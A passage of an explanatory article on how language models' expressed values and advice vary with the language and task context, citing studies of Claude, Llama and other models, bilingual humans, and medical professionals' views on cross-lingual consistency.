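Pourdavood also added a sentence saying which country the user was writing from. This changed the coded view in a quarter of the cases, and 60% of those changes were towards the country's survey average. Since each request ran only once per country, some of the changes must be due to chance. The prompts were all in English, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking in Arabic would change the advice. Jeripity Venkata posed dilemmas in different languages, and the shifts were small.

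The task around a question can matter more than its exact wording. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make more than 1.2 million choices between two options, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models chose between countries, for example by which has the more interesting culture, or between outcomes, such as preventing a death or receiving a sum of money.

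The choices between countries differed significantly in 37% of the comparisons between contexts. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure was also 37%, against 10% when the researchers only reworded the prompt and 5% when they changed the randomness of the sampling. The broad ranking of outcomes hardly moved, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. The finer trade-offs did. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would exchange one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another. (This compares the largest of five estimates with the smallest, so chance alone would put it somewhat above 1.)

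A model that writes a Reddit post may be imitating Reddit users rather than revealing different preferences, and Trhlik and colleagues say they can't separate imitation from a difference in preferences. They tested only English, but if a model expresses different preferences in a school essay than in answers to bare questions, a difference between Hindi and English on bare questions may not hold when users ask for essays. An evaluator could check this by testing every combination of language and task.

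### Values in real conversations

*Claude's values across models and languages*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, uses conversations instead of questionnaires. It covers 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, split roughly equally among 20 languages and among three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7). An automated tool built on Claude marked which of 339 values, such as honesty or encouragement, Claude expressed in each conversation.

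The researchers then reduced the 339 values to four axes, based on which values tended to appear together: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigor, depth versus brevity, and candor versus execution (admitting uncertainty versus delivering a polished result). They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user had expressed.

Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigor in English and Russian. It was most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic. Anthropic gives the example that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of the plan's quality.

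The four axes capture 15% of the variation in the values that Claude expressed. Conversations in the same language also differ along these axes, so the 15% is not the share of variation that language explains.

Like the multiple-choice experiments, the study found that what a model expresses depends partly on the language, even when the requests are similar. It can't confirm the experiments' particular findings, because its axes describe how Claude responds more than which side it takes. For example, a warm reply and a rigorous one can both advise a daughter to take a job abroad. None of the axes corresponds to family duty, immigration or religion.

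The conversations also came from different people. Requests classified under the same task and topic can still differ in ways the adjustments miss, for example if Hindi speakers more often share a first draft and Russian speakers a finished plan. And Claude labelled the values in all 20 languages, so it may have read ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth. Anthropic could test both explanations by translating one set of requests into every language, then translating the replies into a single language before labelling them.

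### People who answer in two languages

Bilingual people also give different answers in different languages. In *Language Influences Public Attitudes toward Gender Equality*, Pérez and Tavits (2019) randomly assigned bilingual people in Estonia to an interview in Estonian or Russian. Those interviewed in Estonian, which has no grammatical gender, expressed more support for gender equality. *Do bilinguals have two personalities?* (Ramírez-Esparza, Gosling and colleagues, 2006) found that Spanish–English bilinguals described themselves as more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious in English. The differences resembled those between people in the United States and Mexico.

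The language of a question can also change answers for reasons other than culture. In *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), Costa, Foucart and colleagues found that people were more willing to push a man off a footbridge to save five others when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. The effect appeared with several pairs of languages, so it probably came from using a second language rather than from the values of any one culture. A model's answers might change in a similar way in its weaker languages, although the mechanism may differ.

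In these studies, bilingual Estonians' answers also shift with the language, and we don't conclude that they have no values. It would be unreasonable to conclude this about a model just because its answers shift. But this doesn't make every shift acceptable. Llama 4 Maverick approved nearly every Swiss referendum in Italian but only about half in French, and no one would explain such a pattern in a person as an ordinary effect of bilingualism. The human studies have the same measurement problem, since Estonian and Russian questionnaires can differ in wording.

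In practice, a bilingual person is usually responsible only for their own choices, and friends who speak both languages can point out a contradiction. But a model talks to millions of people separately, and a user who gets worse advice in Hindi has no easy way to find out.

### Should the answers be the same?

The case for giving consistent answers across languages is strongest where a wrong answer can hurt someone. A drug works the same way whatever language the patient speaks. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o and Qwen3 underestimated the severity of depression when prompted in Chinese rather than English. That would be hard to defend as respect for local culture. On questions of value, a universalist can argue that a woman in Bangladesh has the same claim to advice based on equality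 as a woman in Sweden.

Supporters of adaptation reply that a single answer is often just the American answer. Bui and colleagues describe a chatbot that gave Indian women advice on reproductive health. Its dietary advice lost points on a standard medical benchmark because the fish it named weren't on a list for the US market, and its breastfeeding advice lost points for leaving out US federal law. Official guidelines also differ between countries. American doctors estimate the risk of fractures from osteoporosis with a tool that uses about ten variables, while the tool in German-speaking countries uses more than 50. Advice about family conflict may also need to take into account what will happen to the user who follows it.

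Most of these examples support adapting to the user's circumstances, but language is a poor guide to those. A question in Spanish might come from Madrid, rural Oaxaca or Buenos Aires, and a Hindi speaker in London needs British guidelines in Hindi. When the right advice depends on the country, a model can ask the user which country they are in. Language is a better reason to change an answer's tone than its content, although changing the tone can also change the message, as in the business plan example.

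Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether medical answers should be the same in every language or reflect the culture of the language used. The table shows the average of the three countries' percentages.

| Profession | Respondents | Prefer consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropology | 57 | 19% |
| Medicine | 170 | 54% |
| Language technology | 121 | 61% |

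Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States favoured consistency. The researchers conclude that neither medical professionals nor language technologists have a consensus, partly because most single-country groups didn't differ significantly from an even split. Those groups had only 21 to 60 people each. If about 61% of all 121 language technologists preferred consistency, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

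The wording of the options may have affected the results. The option for consistency mentioned scientific knowledge, and the option for adaptation mentioned cultural identity, so a doctor who wanted scientific answers that follow each country's guidelines had no good choice. The survey also covered only three rich Western countries and recorded only what professionals prefer. It did not test which kind of answer helps patients, and Bui and colleagues found no study that had.

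Eleven open models also answered the question after being told to respond as professionals from the three countries. As medical professionals, the models chose consistency 84% of the time when the prompt was in English, 79% in Spanish and 69% in German.
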